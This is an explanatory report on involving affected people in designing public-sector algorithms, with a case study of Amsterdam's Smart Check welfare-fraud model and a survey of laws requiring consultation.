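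| Own | Run the process and decide | A board of clients decides how to choose, and its choice takes effect |

Delgado and colleagues don't argue that every project should reach the bottom row. They apply the scale separately to why people take part, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form the involvement takes. A project can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a board of formerly homeless people could meet every month for years but discuss only the wording of a form.

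The kidney and heart surveys count as consultation because respondents chose between options that researchers had written. The Los Angeles advisory board had more say, because it objected to a nine-question draft and got a longer one.

### What most projects ask about

Delgado and colleagues read 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

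| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Organisers asked for preferences or values, for example in surveys or interviews | 68 |
| Organisers went back to the same participants at least once | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model, such as its features, objective or cut-offs | 8 |
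| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could decide against using AI | 0 |

The zero in the last row is there because the team looked only for AI projects. The papers also describe what researchers do, and public agencies may behave differently. For a matching system, the most worrying finding is that participants had input into the model in only eight projects, because the model's objective and cut-offs contain most of the value choices. In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leads also decided who took part.

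*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) appears to show the opposite pattern. Of its 131 projects, 85 involved people in defining the problem and 72 involved them in governance. Mushkani classes 39 as community-led and only 6 as public consultation.

The two reviews can't show that practice improved between 2023 and 2026, because they counted different things. Mushkani admitted a project only if public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, which ruled out most of the weak cases. The collection also depends on what is easy to find online, mainly in English and German. More than half of the projects are in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Kenya. Mushkani warns against reading the collection as a census.

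Both reviews found that few projects involved participants in building models. Even in Mushkani's collection, only 16 projects involved them in training a model and 9 in developing one. People who help define a problem may therefore still have no say in how engineers turn it into an objective.

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied how 37 projects found their participants, and also interviewed five researchers. Twenty-four projects involved people who would use the system's output, while 14 involved people the decisions were about. In housing, the first group would be matchers and the second would be clients. Researchers usually started the recruitment, often through organisations they already knew. One interviewee had left out a group because the extra approvals could have added years to the study, and regretted it.

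An appendix to *RelAItionship Building* sorts the projects by Delgado and colleagues' scale, with 9 under consult, 16 under include, 11 under collaborate and 10 under own. Some projects appear in several rows. The team chose projects for variety, so these figures don't show how common each level is. The sorting also shows how hard the scale is to apply. Kuo and colleagues' study of the Pennsylvania homelessness tool appears under both include and own, although the county kept control of the tool that participants were discussing.

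Influence over a design also matters little if nobody uses the design. Three of the five researchers told Kim and colleagues that non-profits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. Sometimes the researchers had moved to another university, and sometimes the organisation had changed how it collected data. The voting models in Pittsburgh were not in use either.

An agency that buys its matching software also depends on whom the supplier consults. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with survey answers from 130 AI practitioners, ten of whom were also interviewed. The guidance recommends involving stakeholders for reasons such as giving affected people more power and spotting risks earlier. The practitioners mostly did it to increase value for customers or to comply with rules, though this finding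 is rough because most of them came from a paid survey panel. The customer for a matching system is the agency, so a supplier could consult its customer thoroughly without ever meeting a homeless person.

None of these reviews compares designs before and after consultation. They record what organisers asked, whom they asked and how often, which shows how much opportunity participants had to influence the designs but not how much they changed them.

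### The charge of participation washing

A consultation that can change very little may still benefit the people who run it. In a 2022 paper, *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues criticised what they call "participation washing". In Kim and colleagues' summary, designers benefit at participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions that weren't made democratically. Birhane and colleagues add that including someone in a group doesn't make them a participant, because a member may never vote, write or act.

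Suppose an agency has already bought a system that ranks clients by risk. It invites 20 clients to a workshop about the screen that will show their place in the queue, then tells its board that it has consulted clients. When an advocate later objects to ranking people by risk at all, officials can reply that clients were consulted. Even if the workshop improved the screen, it made a serious objection easier to dismiss.

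*The Right to AI* (2025), which draws on nine participatory projects, warns that late consultation often feels tokenistic because participants can no longer affect the basic design.

Several researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited consultation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. Others pointed to funding that runs out, pressure to publish quickly and managers who set the targets. A researcher on a public-sector project said that the law gave children no power to decide, although the system affected them. Participants also have other commitments, and one interviewee said that full participation would mean having them come to the office and make every decision together.

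Delgado and colleagues call that last description a straw man. They argue that participation can be worse than none if it exploits participants, strengthens people who already have power or replaces something more meaningful.

Practical constraints excuse only part of what critics object to. Clients may not have time for ten meetings, but telling them at the first one which decisions are still open takes a few minutes, and publishing what the agency changed afterwards takes none of their time. A lack of money doesn't excuse an agency that does neither.

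A better defence of non-binding advice is that elected officials should make the final decision. Such advice can still have influence, as when the lung committee treated its survey as advice and moved a long way towards what respondents wanted. But this defence works only if elected officials get a real chance to decide. In Amsterdam, city councillors learned about a plan to screen welfare applicants by algorithm in the month its pilot was due to begin.

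### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave benefit recipients a formal opportunity to object to its Smart Check model before using it. Smart Check picked out social assistance applications that needed investigation, whereas a housing system allocates something scarce. Applicants therefore had reason to hope that Smart Check wouldn't pick theirs.

According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a caseworker normally decides which welfare applications look suspicious. Investigators can then ask for bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep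 up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, about two years after work on it began. The council has 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates, and advises the city on their behalf. Its comments led the designers to use fewer facts and to drop some that might introduce bias, such as age. This influence was unusual compared with Delgado and colleagues' 80 projects, because it changed the model itself.

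But the council's members withdrew after three meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city carried on. The project's later manager doubted that the council would ever have agreed, given its members' strong feelings about the benefits system. They had reason for those feelings after a national scandal in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

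### What the tests and the pilot measured

The city first tested the model on past applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by citizenship and shows how much they depend on the definition of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
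| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. If two groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation, no model can treat them equally on all four measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

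By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The designers responded by giving more weight in the training data to people with a Western nationality whose applications had needed investigation, and to people with a non-Western nationality whose applications hadn't. When they repeated the test, the gap had almost disappeared.

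The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 to find out whether it was free of bias and whether it chose cases better than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the official register of government algorithms, algoritmes.overheid.nl, gives April to July.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed attention. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The first model had the opposite biases.

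A cut-off that was too low probably explains the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because the pilot was small.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the first human check, leaving no direct comparison. The evidence that the model flagged too many people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it chose them no better than staff did.

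In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

According to a city account on openresearch.amsterdam, however, the pilot did well on its chosen measures, and the project ended because city councillors shared the Participation Council's concerns. The pilot figures and Groot Wassink's own explanation contradict the claim that the pilot did well. The claim about the councillors may be partly right, since officials knew that another biased system would meet strong opposition.

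So the council got what it had asked for, 20 months later, but its objection alone had not been enough. Even after the poor results, staff wanted about another year to improve the model. If the pilot had gone well, the city might have kept using the model despite the objection.

### Objections that a fairer model wouldn't have answered

The Participation Council also called the model disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. It would flag 121 people, 97 of them wrongly. Making wrong flags equally common among men and women wouldn't reduce their number. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. But a bias test still can't determine how many needless investigations are acceptable for each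 correct one, so someone has to decide.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting one bias can leave others. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still treat migrant women unfairly. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality widened the gap. The city hadn't tested for bias against parents.

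De Zwart also questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", making mistakes harder to correct. These objections would apply even to a model with equal error rates for every group. An appeal to a named official might address part of Kroon's concern, but de Zwart's objection would rule out the model.

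Some critics wanted a different objective. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, thought the city should deal with benefits that lag behind living costs, constant demands for paperwork and its own distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply. The council could get variables removed from Smart Check, but it had no way to replace the project with such an algorithm.

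After dropping the model, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. It promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times. Van der Vliet pointed out that the council had always called the manual process discriminatory too. The city had acted on the council's objection to the algorithm but left that complaint unresolved.

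### Which rules require consultation

The Dutch Participation Act requires municipalities to make rules for involving benefit recipients, including rules that let them advise on policy proposals. The advice doesn't bind the municipality, so Amsterdam could lawfully continue after hearing the council's objection. The rules below don't make the answers binding either.

| Rule | Who should be heard | Position |
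|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Nobody in particular; the agency must identify affected groups | Adopted in 2024; duty originally due to start in August 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Stakeholders and the public, "as appropriate" | Open for signature since September 2024; binds only states that ratify it |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | End users and the public, where appropriate | Issued in April 2025, with a year to comply |
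| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | No fixed group; departments must report whom they engaged | In effect since 2019 and revised since |
| US Continuum of Care rules | Homeless or formerly homeless people, providers and some grant recipients | Interim rule of 2012 and notice of 2017 |

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a public body must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services count as high-risk, and the Act's introductory text mentions housing assistance. The body must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. It must also notify the regulator of the results.

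The article doesn't require the body to consult those groups. A recital, which helps to interpret the law but creates no duty, suggests only that public bodies "could" involve the groups' representatives. Kallina and colleagues quote a passage of the Act that promotes stakeholders' participation in design, but the passage is in a chapter on voluntary codes of conduct. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest, so an agency needs to confirm the current start date before relying on Article 27.

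The Council of Europe's convention comes closer to a duty to listen. Governments that join must ensure that the views of people whose rights an AI system may affect are considered, where appropriate, in managing its risks. They must also seek to ensure public discussion of important questions about AI. But the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect, and "where appropriate" leaves each government a lot of discretion.

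In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. It replaced a 2024 memorandum that told agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones. The new one refers instead to end users and the public. The end user of a matching system is usually a caseworker, so an agency could meet much of this provision by asking its own staff. The memorandum doesn't govern counties that run their own systems, such as Los Angeles.

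Canada's directive also covers federal departments. Before launching an automated decision system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, a questionnaire whose score determines which safeguards apply. The questionnaire asks whom the department has consulted inside and outside government. Publishing the answers lets critics see when a department has consulted only other officials, but it doesn't give clients a right to be heard.

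The US rules on homelessness funding are older and apply whether a community uses a paper questionnaire or an algorithm. Each Continuum of Care must write standards for deciding who gets priority for housing, in consultation with local recipients of another federal homelessness grant. Under HUD's 2017 notice, it must also ask participating projects and households at least once a year how well its coordinated entry process is working. HUD and local authorities are in dispute over funding during 2026, so communities should check these requirements against HUD's current conditions.

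The funding rules also require more than consultation. At least one person on each Continuum of Care's board must be homeless or formerly homeless, and organisations that receive the money must normally have such a person on their own board or policymaking body. A voting member takes part in the decision itself, which none of the AI rules requires. On a board of 15, though, one member has less than 7% of the votes and can't speak for clients who disagree with one another.
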